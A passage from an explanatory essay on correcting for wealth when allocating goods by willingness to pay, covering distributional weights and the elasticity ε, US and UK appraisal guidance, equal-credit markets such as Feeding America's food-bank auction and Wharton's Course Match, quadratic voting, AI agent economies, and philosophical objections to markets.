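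Bar-Gill proposes adjusting each bid to what a person in the middle of the wealth distribution would pay for the same benefit. In his two-person examples, where the middle is halfway between the two fortunes, the analyst multiplies the poorer person's bid by 2.2 to 2.64 when the other person is 3.4 times as rich, and by 7.85 to 24.64 when the other person is 14.7 times as rich. The multiplier grows with the stakes because the poorer person's bid stops rising once they have nothing left to offer. A formula based only on income doesn't account for this limit, so it corrects too little when people are bidding for something like life-saving surgery.

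If ε is too high, weighting overcorrects. Suppose A would gain 0.05 from the appointment and B would still gain 0.03, so A should have it. At ε = 1, A wins by $1,951 to $1,182. At ε = 1.4, B wins by $1,560 to $1,352. The designer has replaced a bias towards the rich with a smaller bias towards the poor. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might accept that, but a utilitarian should not.

The exact value of ε hardly matters in the original example, because B gets the appointment at any ε above about 0.32, which is lower than almost anyone recommends. A designer can calculate this break-even value for each kind of decision, and needs to worry about the right ε only when the break-even value falls within the range that people seriously defend.

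### Estimating the elasticity

The UK Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom's (2026) independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which assesses the evidence on ε. The Treasury needs ε for both distributional weights and the discount rate, the rate at which a government reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. ε affects the discount rate because an extra pound will do less for future people if they are richer.

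Economists estimate ε in several ways, and for the UK the main results are these:

| Evidence | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|
| Happiness surveys | 1.32 |
| Recent income tax schedule | 1.52 |
| Tax schedules, 1949 to 2010 | about 1.57 |
| How spending responds to interest rates | 1.58 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.19 |

The tax method assumes that politicians set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. If that is right, then

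ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

A tax system that takes 40 percent of someone's last pound and 29 percent of their income overall implies an ε of about 1.5. A flat tax, which takes the same share of income from everyone, implies exactly 1. This evidence is attractive because it comes from collective decisions about how much to take from whom. But politicians also design taxes to raise revenue, keep people working and win elections, so a tax schedule is a rather noisy record of their views on sacrifice.

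The methods based on spending and insurance use people's decisions about their own money. Someone who strongly dislikes uneven spending from year to year will not shift much spending between years when interest rates change, and someone who strongly dislikes risk will buy more insurance. Both habits suggest that marginal utility falls quickly. They are less direct evidence about how to compare one person's dollar with another's, so Freeman and Groom give them less weight. Happiness surveys bear more directly on that comparison, but they depend on people using the answer scale in the same way.

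Groom and Maddison pooled the UK estimates of ε in 2019 and got 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.44 to 1.61. Experts tend to choose lower numbers. In a 2018 survey of economists, the mean recommendation was 1.35 and the median 1. The review's survey also had a median of 1, though the experts in it had a median of 1.4. One respondent called ε "a rather arbitrary number" and advised leaving it at 1.

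One way to judge these values of ε is to consider how much money a government should be willing to lose when it transfers a small amount from one person to another who has half the income. If ε is 1, the transfer is worth making as long as no more than half the money is lost along the way. The acceptable loss rises to 58 percent at 1.25, 65 percent at 1.5, and 75 percent at 2. Someone who thinks a 75 percent loss is too much has a reason to reject an ε of 2, even if the insurance data support it.

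Freeman and Groom recommend a value of 1.25 for both discounting and distributional weights. They present this as a judgement, not an estimate from any one method. They accept that the two uses differ in principle, and using one value for both is partly a matter of convenience.

A wider search would find a wider range of values. Studies of foreign aid sometimes imply values below 1, and some laboratory experiments imply values well above 2. For decisions within one country, a value between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable. Over that range, the weight on B's dollar rises from 5 times the weight on A's to about 11 times. The choice of value will determine the outcome of close decisions, and a designer should acknowledge that the data do not settle it.

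### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

Governments have used weights only occasionally. The World Bank adopted them for a time. The UK's official guidance recommended them in 2003, but the US guidance of that year did not mention them, and Adler found that American officials had rarely if ever used them.

That guidance is Circular A-4, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final version that November. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final text kept the draft's recommendations on distributional weights. Agencies could use the formula given above, with ε set at 1.4. OMB put the same formula in Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending. Liscow and Sunstein defend this approach in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*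 on the ground that analysis should aim at welfare.

Many specialists disagreed. The past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis wrote to OMB to oppose the weights. The signers included Arnold Harberger, who had proposed half a century earlier that dollars be added up regardless of who gets them.

The weights lasted about fifteen months. On January 31, 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) records that OMB did so in February. The order is mostly about cutting regulation. It requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and gives no argument about distributional weights. The reversal is therefore evidence about politics, but little evidence about whether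 the weights were sound.

The UK has kept them. The UK government's *Green Book (2026)*, its manual for appraising public spending, gives this formula in the edition of February 2026:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

The UK government uses the American formula with a different ε. Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They may decide whether weighting is worth the effort for a particular proposal, but if they use it, they must show the weighted figures beside the unweighted ones.

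Freeman and Groom go further, advising the Treasury to require both totals for any project that affects rich and poor very differently. They also advise bringing the 1.3 into line with the discount rate, which currently assumes an ε of 1.

Showing both totals is a sensible rule, because the decision maker can then see when the answer depends on the weights. The rule is harder to follow in an automated allocator, where nobody looks at most decisions. A designer could still run both calculations on past cases and study those where the results differ.

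### Who has the right to choose the weights?

One complaint about Circular A-4 was that economists in a government office have no special authority to decide how much a rich person's dollar should count. On this view, they can estimate who gains and who loses, and elected politicians can decide how to weigh those gains and losses. Kaldor had said much the same about compensating landlords.

The complaint is partly fair. A value judgement in a formula can escape notice, and few members of the public could tell from an exponent of 1.4 that a dollar would count as only 28 cents for someone on 2.5 times the median income. But using an unweighted total is a value judgement too. It sets ε to zero, and no serious estimate of how wellbeing depends on income puts it at zero. If politicians review the gains and losses group by group, an analyst can give them unweighted figures and let them decide,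 but no such review happens when an allocator just picks the option with the highest total.

### Spending more on property than it is worth

A more practical objection is that weighting can waste money. Suppose a flood is certain to destroy belongings that are worth $10,000 to B. With ε at 1.4, an agency would count the loss as $26,390 and could justify spending $26,000 of median taxpayers' money on a barrier. B would rather have $15,000 in cash than the barrier. Giving B the cash instead would save the taxpayers $11,000, so everyone would be better off.

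Weighted analysis can make an expensive way of helping poor people look attractive even when a cheaper one, such as cash, is available. That is a good reason to pay cash where possible. But an agency that builds flood defences may have no power to send out cheques, and a system that allocates appointments usually has none. If the only alternative to a flood barrier is no help at all, the barrier may still be worth building even though cash would be better.

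The weights can also produce odd comparisons. If A owns belongings worth $50,000, an agency using the same ε would count their loss as about $13,900, roughly half of what it would count for the loss of B's $10,000 worth of belongings. This happens whenever ε is above 1 and people own property in proportion to their income. At an ε of exactly 1, the two losses would count equally. Counting A's larger loss for less has some justification, because richer people can more easily replace what they lose, but it is far from how most people think about property damage.

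Mixed-income neighbourhoods create another difficulty. Suppose the flood barrier costs taxpayers $22,000 per house. Two houses like B's would count for $26,390 each, and the barrier would pass. If A lives in one of them, the average drops to about $20,100 and the barrier fails, so B loses protection by having a rich neighbour. This happens because A's benefits are weighted down while someone else pays A's share. Weighting the costs again solves the problem. If A pays $22,000 towards the barrier, that cost counts for only about $6,100, and the barrier passes easily.

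### One value for every life

The value of a statistical life is the most widely used correction for wealth, though it doesn't look like a weight. It is the single figure that US agencies generally use to value reductions in the risk of death, regardless of income. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The figure applies only to small reductions in risk.

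Poorer people would pay less than $100 for that reduction and richer people would pay more. Using $100 for everyone has the same effect as multiplying the amount each person would pay by a weight. A person who would pay $50 gets a weight of 2, and a person who would pay $200 gets a weight of one half. If the amount people would pay rose in proportion to their incomes, using a single value would be equivalent to using distributional weights with an ε of 1.

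So an analyst who starts with a single value and then applies income weights weights the same lives twice. At ε = 1.4, the $10 million would become $26.4 million for someone at B's level and $2.8 million for someone at A's. A programme that saved one poor person would rank above an equally costly one that saved nine rich people. Critics of the draft Circular A-4 raised this objection, and the final version told agencies not to apply income weights to the standard value of a statistical life.

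OMB explained that people's WTP for safety also rises by 1.4 percent when their income rises by 1 percent, so using the single value is already equivalent to weighting. Most studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs find a smaller rise, of about 0.5 to 0.7 percent. If those studies are right, using the single value applies only part of the weighting, and the exemption looks like a matter of convenience.

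There is a better argument for it. In a simple model, what a person would pay to avoid a small risk of death, per unit of risk, is

u(y) / u′(y),

the wellbeing they would lose by dying divided by the value to them of a dollar. Multiplying by u′(y), as a utilitarian weight does, leaves u(y). This rises with income, so a consistent utilitarian using this model would never count a poor person's life for more than a rich person's. The nine-to-one result comes entirely from applying a weight to a figure that is already an average.

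Uncomfortably, the model also values the rich person's life slightly more. It implies that WTP for safety should rise by at least ε percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which contradicts the wage studies if ε is 1.4. Either the wage studies miss something, or ε is lower than the tax data suggest, or people differ in ways that the model leaves out. The case for a single value therefore rests mainly on the principle that a government should protect everyone's life equally, which seems more secure than any estimate of ε.

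Using a single value for every life corrects for wealth only where an agency puts a price on the lives at stake. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency will stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. If the agency still counts industry's costs in dollars but not the health gains, valuing every life equally no longer affects the total.

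### When nobody knows the incomes

An analyst often knows which region or age group a policy will affect but not what each person earns. An online allocator may have only each person's postcode. The usual solution is to give the whole group one weight, based on its median income.

That works well only if the benefits go to people near the middle of the group. Suppose a group has two members, with incomes of $10,000 and $30,000, and the national median is $40,000. At ε = 1, their individual weights are 4 and 1.33. If they benefit equally, the correct weight for the group is the average, 2.67, but a weight based on the middle income of $20,000 would be 2. If the richer member gets three-quarters of the benefit, 2 is correct. Using a group weight therefore requires an assumption about who in the group will gain.

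Freeman and Groom measure the error by simulating an income distribution similar to the UK's, divided into fifths, with ε set at 1.3. In the poorest fifth, individual weights average 4.08 relative to the national mean. The weight based on that fifth's median income is 3.44, about a sixth too low if everyone benefits equally. The shortcut therefore tends to give too little weight to the poorest people in a poor group, though the error is much smaller than with no weights.

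Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies and nonprofit organisations could apply weights. This is plausible for governments, which hold tax records and run household surveys, but harder for a private company. If it asks users for their incomes and gives poorer users priority, some will understate what they earn. If it guesses incomes from postcodes or phones, it will get many of them wrong, and it will have to collect personal information that users may prefer to keep private. The company can probably do no better than apply rough weights to broad groups and check whether the ranking changes when the income estimates do.

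### Measuring in something other than money

Measuring benefits in a unit other than dollars, such as hours of waiting, doesn't avoid the need for weights because, as Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out, measuring in any unit favours the people who have plenty of it.

Suppose an hour of free time is worth $50 to A and $10 to B. A would wait about 20 hours for the appointment and B about 59, so B now wins, as B should. Now suppose a third user, C, has the same $20,000 as B, works two jobs and looks after a parent. C would gain 0.04 units of utility from the appointment, the most of the three, and would pay $784 for it. But an hour of free time is worth $40 to C, so C would wait just under 20 hours and come last.

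The designer could fix this by weighting each person's hours by how much an hour matters to them. For small gains, that gives the same ranking as weighting their dollars by how much a dollar matters to them. A designer who switches units therefore still needs weights, but has to base them on different information, and it is usually easier to learn how much money people have than how much time they can spare.

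## The case for equal budgets or equal votes in place of money

Distributional weights adjust a bid after someone makes it. A designer could instead change what people bid with. On this view, bidding is a good way for people to express how much they care, because they give up the chance to have something else, and the problem is that some people have more money to bid than others. An equal-budget market gives everyone the same amount of a special currency that money cannot buy. Equal votes apply the same idea to decisions that bind a whole group.

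### Dworkin's island

Dworkin attacked wealth maximisation as a goal but was willing to use an auction. In a two-part 1981 article, he imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an uninhabited island. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake, and an auctioneer puts a price on everything on the island. Prices rise for things that too many people want and fall for things that nobody wants. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes how the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to repeat the process.

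The outcome must pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no survivor prefer someone else's bundle to their own. It does, because everyone had the same number of clamshells, so a survivor who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it.

Identical shares of everything would also pass the test, without an auction. But in Dworkin's example, the auctioneer trades the whole island's produce for plovers' eggs and claret, then divides these equally. Nobody would envy anybody, yet a survivor who disliked both would have a fair complaint. Dworkin used this example to explain why he wanted an auction, which lets people's tastes shape the bundles and charges each person according to how much others wanted the same things. Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) remark that this role for a market is surprising, since people usually describe markets as a source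 of inequality.

### Three goods and 100 credits each

Economists call the outcome of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) defines it as a set of prices and an allocation in which everyone buys their favorite of the bundles their equal budget can cover, and these purchases together use up the supply.

Suppose users A and B, who have $100,000 and $20,000 as before, want computing time, tutoring and studio time. The system can split any of these between them. Each point in the table is a gain of 0.0001 units of utility, worth about $10 to A and $2 to B.

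| | Computing | Tutoring | Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain, in points | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B's gain, in points | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| A's WTP | $600 | $300 | $100 |
| B's WTP | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Price in credits | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If they bid in dollars, A wins everything and gains 100 points, while B gains nothing. Suppose instead that each has 100 credits. At the prices in the bottom row, A can do no better than spend all 100 on computing, and B's best choice is to buy the tutoring and the studio time. A gains 60 points and B gains 80. Neither would want the other's bundle, which would give A only 40 points and B only 20. If computing cost only 60 credits, A would spend the other 40 on tutoring, and demand for tutoring would exceed supply.

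The way people spend credits shows how much each person wants one thing compared with another, but not who would gain more overall. If all of B's gains were ten times as large, B would spend the credits the same way. Goel and Plaut (2020) point out in *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* that this is true of fixed budgets in general, because people always spend the whole budget regardless of how much they stand to gain.

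When there is only one thing to allocate, credits don't show how much each person would gain from it. In the original appointment example, A and B would both stake all 100 credits, although B would gain three times as much. In 1979 Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed allocating indivisible things by letting people buy chances of getting them. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that with equal budgets this leaves nobody envious under a wide range of preferences. For a single appointment, though, the method amounts to a coin toss between A and B.

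Credits do much better over a long series. In the earlier model of many appointments, B did far worse than A when the system ranked the two users by WTP. If each user had the same stock of credits to spread over the whole series, both would do as well as if every appointment went to whoever gained more from it.

### Food banks that bid with shares

The largest working example is run by Feeding America, an American charity that passes truckloads of donated food from manufacturers and shops to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each load to the food bank at the head of a queue, whose order depended on how many poor people each food bank served and how much food it had recently received. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), by an economist who helped to redesign the system, describes the Idaho food bank being offered potatoes when it already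 had a warehouse full of them.

Charging real money would have revealed what each food bank wanted, but it would also have favoured those with rich donors nearby. So the designers invented a currency called shares. Food banks submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bid wins each load. Every night the system redistributes the spent shares. Shares cannot buy anything else or be exchanged for dollars.

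Each food bank's budget is roughly proportional to the number of poor people in its area, so the equality is between the people who eat the food rather than between food banks. The designers also worried about small food banks, so they let these borrow shares, bid jointly for part of a truckload, or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. One member of the design group told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users.

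The bids showed differences that had been invisible under the queue. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mostly because food banks already had so much produce. Food banks that tended to choose cheaper food got 66 percent more of it than under the queue, and 10 percent more expensive food. They got more of both because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

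Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year, and that small food banks obtained 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, models the bids from 2014 to 2017 and finds a gain equivalent to 32.7 percent more food, with about 88 percent of food banks better off. These effects are large, but the currency accounts for only part of them. Altmann attributes 36 percent of the improvement to letting food banks signal how much they want a load, and 48 percent to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. Altmann infers the gains from the bids, so the estimate assumes that food banks know what their clients need.

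Dividing purchasing power fairly does not guarantee anyone a particular good. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that badly wanted a truckload of baby formula during a government shutdown. The truckload went to a New York food bank for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had.

### Courses at Wharton

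Equal budgets also need a sensible bidding system. Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, used to give students fake money to bid for courses in an auction. Students had to guess each course's price. Bidding too high wasted fake money and bidding too low lost the seat, so a student with plenty to spend could end up with no courses. Only 28 percent of students thought the auction was fair. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) notes that many universities still ask students to spread points over courses, and that students can gain by misreporting what they want.

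*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that replaced the auction in 2013. Each student rates courses from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. A computer then tries different sets of prices. For each set, it finds the best timetable within each student's budget, then raises the prices of courses that are too full and lowers the prices of courses with empty seats. Once demand fits the available seats, each student gets the timetable found for them at those prices. Students don't have to guess prices, because the computer in effect bids for them after it has found the prices.

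Budgets within a year group are only nearly equal, because with exactly equal budgets there may be no prices that match demand to the available seats. If two students with identical budgets both want the last seat in a course, no price will let only one of them afford it. Wharton therefore gives each second-year student 5,000 tokens plus a random bonus of up to 80. Some envy remains, but under the basic method, removing one course from the envied timetable would always end it. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, go further and draw everyone's budget at random from the same distribution, so people have equal prospects even if their final budgets differ.

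| | Last year of the auction | First year of Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rated the system effective | 24% | 53% |
| Students satisfied with their timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses (autumn) | 32% | 13% |

The designers themselves compared two successive years, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. A laboratory test also supports the new method. Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, found that it reduced envy, but that mistakes in reporting preferences did real damage. People found it harder to report how much they preferred one course to another than to rank courses. This weakens the case for credits, which depends on people being able to express strength of preference. Students might also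 misreport their preferences deliberately. *Further progress on course allocation, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang* (2023) reports that the theoretical guarantee of honesty for very large markets does not hold in markets of realistic size, though profitable lies were hard to find and the problem seems fixable.

### Quadratic voting

Some decisions, such as which park a city should build, apply to everyone, so people cannot each buy what they prefer. Giving everyone one vote removes the influence of wealth but ignores how much people care, so a majority with a weak preference can defeat a minority with much at stake.

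Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and colleagues developed in the 2010s, lets people cast several votes. The total cost is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote therefore costs more than the last. The second costs 3 credits, the third 5 and the tenth 19.

To see why the price is a square, write g for what a voter would gain if their side won, q for the chance that one more vote decides the result, and λ for the wellbeing the voter could get by spending a credit on something else. After casting v votes, another one costs about 2v credits. The voter keeps buying until the next vote is no longer worth its cost, which happens when

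q × g = 2v × λ, or v = (q × g) / 2λ.

If q and λ are the same for everyone, a voter who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes. If every vote had the same price, people with strong feelings would instead buy all the votes they could afford, and people with mild feelings would buy none.

If people pay for votes in dollars, λ is the marginal utility of money, so for small stakes votes are proportional to WTP and carry the same wealth weighting. Some versions of the scheme refund the proceeds equally to all voters, which helps poorer voters financially but barely changes the vote totals. If everyone instead gets 100 credits that can be used only on the ballot, λ depends on the other issues the voter cares about, not on their wealth.

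Suppose A and B disagree about three issues, and each gains as much from winning an issue as from the corresponding good. They can cast fractions of a vote, and they expect all three results to be equally close.

| Issue | A's gain | B's gain | Ratio of A's votes to B's, paying in dollars | A's and B's votes, with 100 credits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 30 to 2 | 8.8 and 3.3 |
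| Second | 30 | 40 | 15 to 4 | 4.4 and 6.7 |
| Third | 10 | 40 | 5 to 4 | 1.5 and 6.7 |

With dollars, A wins all three issues. With credits, A wins the first and B wins the other two, so in this case each issue goes to the person with more to gain from it. But this works only if the ballot has several issues. If there were only one, everybody would spend all their credits on it and cast ten votes, so the result would be an ordinary majority vote.

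Charging in proportion to the square of the quantity bought does not by itself remove the influence of wealth. Goel and Plaut study charges that rise faster than the quantity bought, as many water tariffs do. Suppose one household would pay five times as much per litre as another, however much water each already had. In their model, a flat price per litre gives the first household all the water, and a squared charge gives it five-sixths. The squared charge leaves the second household better off, but if the first is willing to pay more only because it is richer, its wealth alone still gives it five times as much water.

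Quadratic voting, in which n votes on an issue use n² credits, also gives people an incentive to create fake identities. One account with 100 credits can cast ten votes on an issue, but four accounts with 25 credits each can cast twenty. The incentive is stronger if every new account comes with its own 100 credits.

### The same currency for every agent

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply Dworkin's auction to AI agents that act for individual users. They expect these agents to compete for shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets and priority in a task queue. If each user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, the agents can bid with equal purchasing power. The auction should pass Dworkin's test, which is that no user prefers another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

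The currency would also let agents trade favours over time. In one of their scenarios, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The agent whose user cares less gives way in exchange for some of the other agent's currency, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user. This resembles the long series of appointments, in which people do well by conceding when little is at stake for them.

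Nobody has tested the full proposal. For it to work, the agents would need to understand their users well enough to bid sensibly, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that large bids might need the user's approval. They also suggest that users prove they are distinct human beings before receiving any currency, since one person with a thousand agents could otherwise collect a thousand budgets.

### A rule trained to win votes

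An earlier experiment gave people equal votes on how to divide money. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, up to 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

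The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

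Under the last rule, rich players lose half of what they contribute, and in the experiment they were reluctant to contribute.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find a rule that these simulated players would vote for. The learned rule rewarded players mostly for the fraction of their coins they put in, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. New groups played under this rule and a rival, then voted on which to use for a final round, with one vote per player regardless of how many coins each had started with.

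The learned rule won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares, 61 percent against payment in proportion to coins, and 54.5 percent against payment in proportion to the fraction contributed. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players had 2 coins each, it took 47 percent of the votes against the fraction-based rule and had no reliable advantage over it. It also won 63 percent against human referees who had trained for about an hour.

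Equal votes did not lead to confiscation in this experiment, at least among people who had tried both rules before voting, even though poorer players outnumbered the rich player three to one in every group. Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, and in unequal groups it more or less took from the rich player. Rich players stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and the rule lost to the original one by 57 percent to 43. The experiment is weaker evidence about real politics or large AI systems, where voters rarely get to try two policies in quick succession.

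### When people can sell their credits

Equal budgets keep wealth from affecting the outcome only if money cannot buy credits. Suppose the operator of the three-goods market sold A another 400 credits. A would then win the tutoring as well as the computing, and B would be left with the studio time. The operator would keep A's money, and B would receive no compensation for losing the tutoring.

Sales between users, by contrast, can benefit both sides. After the credit market closes, B holds the tutoring, which is worth $80 to B and $300 to A. If A buys it for $200, A gains $100 and B gains $120. The sale passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, and A actually pays the compensation. A ban on such sales therefore deprives poorer users of these gains, and its defenders need to justify it, perhaps by the worry that people short of cash will sell things they badly need.

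A designer who wants to ban exchange for money can make the good non-transferable, as a university does with a place on a course. It is harder to stop one agent from secretly paying another to lose an auction. Tomašev and colleagues would allow some exchange between virtual and ordinary currency but want rules and human oversight to limit it. Looser limits will make the result depend more on wealth.

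### Equal credits and unequal needs

Two people with the same budget may need very different things. A user with a chronic illness might spend every credit on medical appointments while a healthy user spends theirs on holidays. The outcome can pass the envy test, because the ill user would not trade the appointments for the holidays. The ill user still envies the other's health, but the test compares only what each user bought.

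In the long series of appointments, suppose B is ill, so that B's possible gain from each appointment ranges up to three times A's maximum. If each appointment went to whoever would gain more from it, B would get five-sixths of them. With equal budgets, B would get only half, because credits do not show that B's gains are larger.

To address this difficulty, Dworkin wanted a distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", as quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), so that it would reflect people's choices but not their luck in health or talent. He proposed using an imaginary insurance market to work out how much cover against illness or disability people would buy if they had equal resources and faced equal risks, and then taxing and compensating them accordingly. In a credit system, this would mean giving extra credits to people who suffer bad luck they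 would have insured against.

Feeding America's simpler answer is to set budgets by need. This works well when there is a reasonable measure of need, such as the number of poor people in an area, but it is harder for individuals. To send five-sixths of the appointments to B, the designer would have to give B 13 times as many credits as A, even though B's possible gains are only three times as large. Each credit would have to buy the same amount of wellbeing for both users, and B would end up with 13 times as much wellbeing as A. Working out that ratio requires an interpersonal comparison, which many designers hoped credits would let them avoid.

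### Skilled bidders and absent ones

Equal currency does not make agents equally good at spending it. There is some evidence that stronger agents win better deals for their users, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a better bidding strategy could restore the advantage that equal budgets were meant to remove. The best answer to this problem is Wharton's, where every student uses the same program to bid. An operator could likewise have agents report only what their users want and leave the bidding to a common system. A more capable agent might still describe its user's wishes more accurately, but it could not gain much by outguessing the others.

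Feeding America took smaller precautions. Bids are sealed, and food banks can see each load at least two hours before bidding closes, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch the screen until the last second. Up to 2011, food banks had asked Feeding America to bid for them only while a director was on holiday. This suggests that food banks could compete on fairly equal terms, but they are permanent organisations with staff, and many individual users would lack the time and experience.

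People without agents pose a harder problem. If two out of ten users never spend their credits, they lose their share without being outbid, and the other eight each get a quarter more. Tomašev and colleagues say that such people need an additional mechanism. The operator could assign them a default agent, which would have to guess what they want, or keep some of the goods out of the auction. A clinic that expects a fifth of its patients to have no agent could hold back a fifth of its appointments for people who phone.

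## The case against settling some choices by money at all

Bids still decide who gets what under distributional weights or equal budgets. Some political philosophers object to bidding itself for certain goods, and would do so even if everyone were equally rich. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) names Michael Walzer, Elizabeth Anderson, Michael Sandel, Margaret Jane Radin and Debra Satz among those who think that some goods should never have a price or go to whoever can pay. They have different reasons and would be satisfied by different remedies.

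### Different ways of valuing

Anderson (1990), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, asks what distinguishes economic goods from other kinds. Her answer starts from the idea that people value things in different ways, as well as to different degrees. A person might love a child, respect a colleague and merely use a kettle. A price suits the kettle because it records only how much someone wants a thing, not the way they value it.

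Pomona College's notes, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, list five features of goods that belong on the market. People trade them impersonally, and each side looks after its own interests. Only the buyer gets the benefit. The seller responds to what the buyer wants, whatever the reason for wanting it. An unhappy buyer leaves instead of arguing for a change. Medical care fits this description badly, since a doctor is supposed to respond to what patients need. The notes give Anderson's example of professionals in for-profit firms, who can be pressured to perform unnecessary procedures on people who can pay and to give inferior care to people who can't.

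Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, applies the same idea to government. She argues that analysts who treat human life and the environment only as commodities overlook their role in public life. This criticism clearly applies to the value of a statistical life. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency based its figure, then about $6.1 million, mostly on studies of real risks, including what workers earn for facing them. On Anderson's view, a worker who takes a dangerous job to support a family is meeting a responsibility, so the choice does not show what a life is worth.

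An analyst can answer that the figure measures only what people give up for a little more safety. That answer is fair as long as officials treat the figure as one consideration among several, but it is less convincing when the figure alone determines the decision.

### Keeping money in its place

Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that how a good should be distributed depends on what it means to the people who share it. A society that understands medicine as a response to illness should distribute it by need, while public office should go to qualified people and political power should depend on persuasion and votes. Walzer worries less about some people being able to afford yachts than about dominance, where having one good, usually money, lets people command all the others. In 1863, for example, the US government let men drafted for the Civil War pay $300 to stay at home. Congress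 could correct this by ending the sale of exemptions, without equalising incomes.

This helps a designer, who can keep money out of a clinic's booking system but cannot change the distribution of wealth. It helps less where people disagree about what a good means. Satz (2010), in *Why some things should not be for sale*, relies less on meanings and more on whether a market exploits vulnerable people or undermines their standing as equals.

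In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, Sandel (2013) separates two objections to markets that people often confuse. One is about fairness. A desperately poor peasant who sells a kidney may not have chosen freely, and a market in children would leave poorer parents unable to afford one. The other is about corruption. Putting a price on children would treat them as objects and weaken the norm that parents love them unconditionally. Greater equality of wealth would weaken the fairness objection but not the corruption objection. If a system gave everyone 100 credits and let them buy their way out of jury service, it would be fair in one sense, but Sandel could still object to it as corrupting.

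Part of the corruption argument is a prediction that payment drives out better motives. The evidence is mixed. Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due* cites a large Swiss field experiment from 2008, in which Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer found that offering lottery tickets brought more people to blood drives. So a reward can increase the supply of something people usually give freely. The rest of Sandel's argument is a moral judgement, which can't be tested by counting donors. In Sandel's view, even the economist Alvin Roth's kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors without payment, presuppose that giving an organ is acceptable.

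### Learning to want less

Amartya Sen's argument in *The Standard of Living* (1985) concerns the bidders rather than the goods. He observes that a poor person can offer less money for what they want, and may also come to want less. People whom society has treated badly stop desiring things that others desire with confidence, because they have given up hope or fear disappointment. Unlike Robbins, Sen thinks that science can compare people's desires. He writes that "the issue is not impossibility, but distortion", meaning that the comparison is a poor guide to how well people live.

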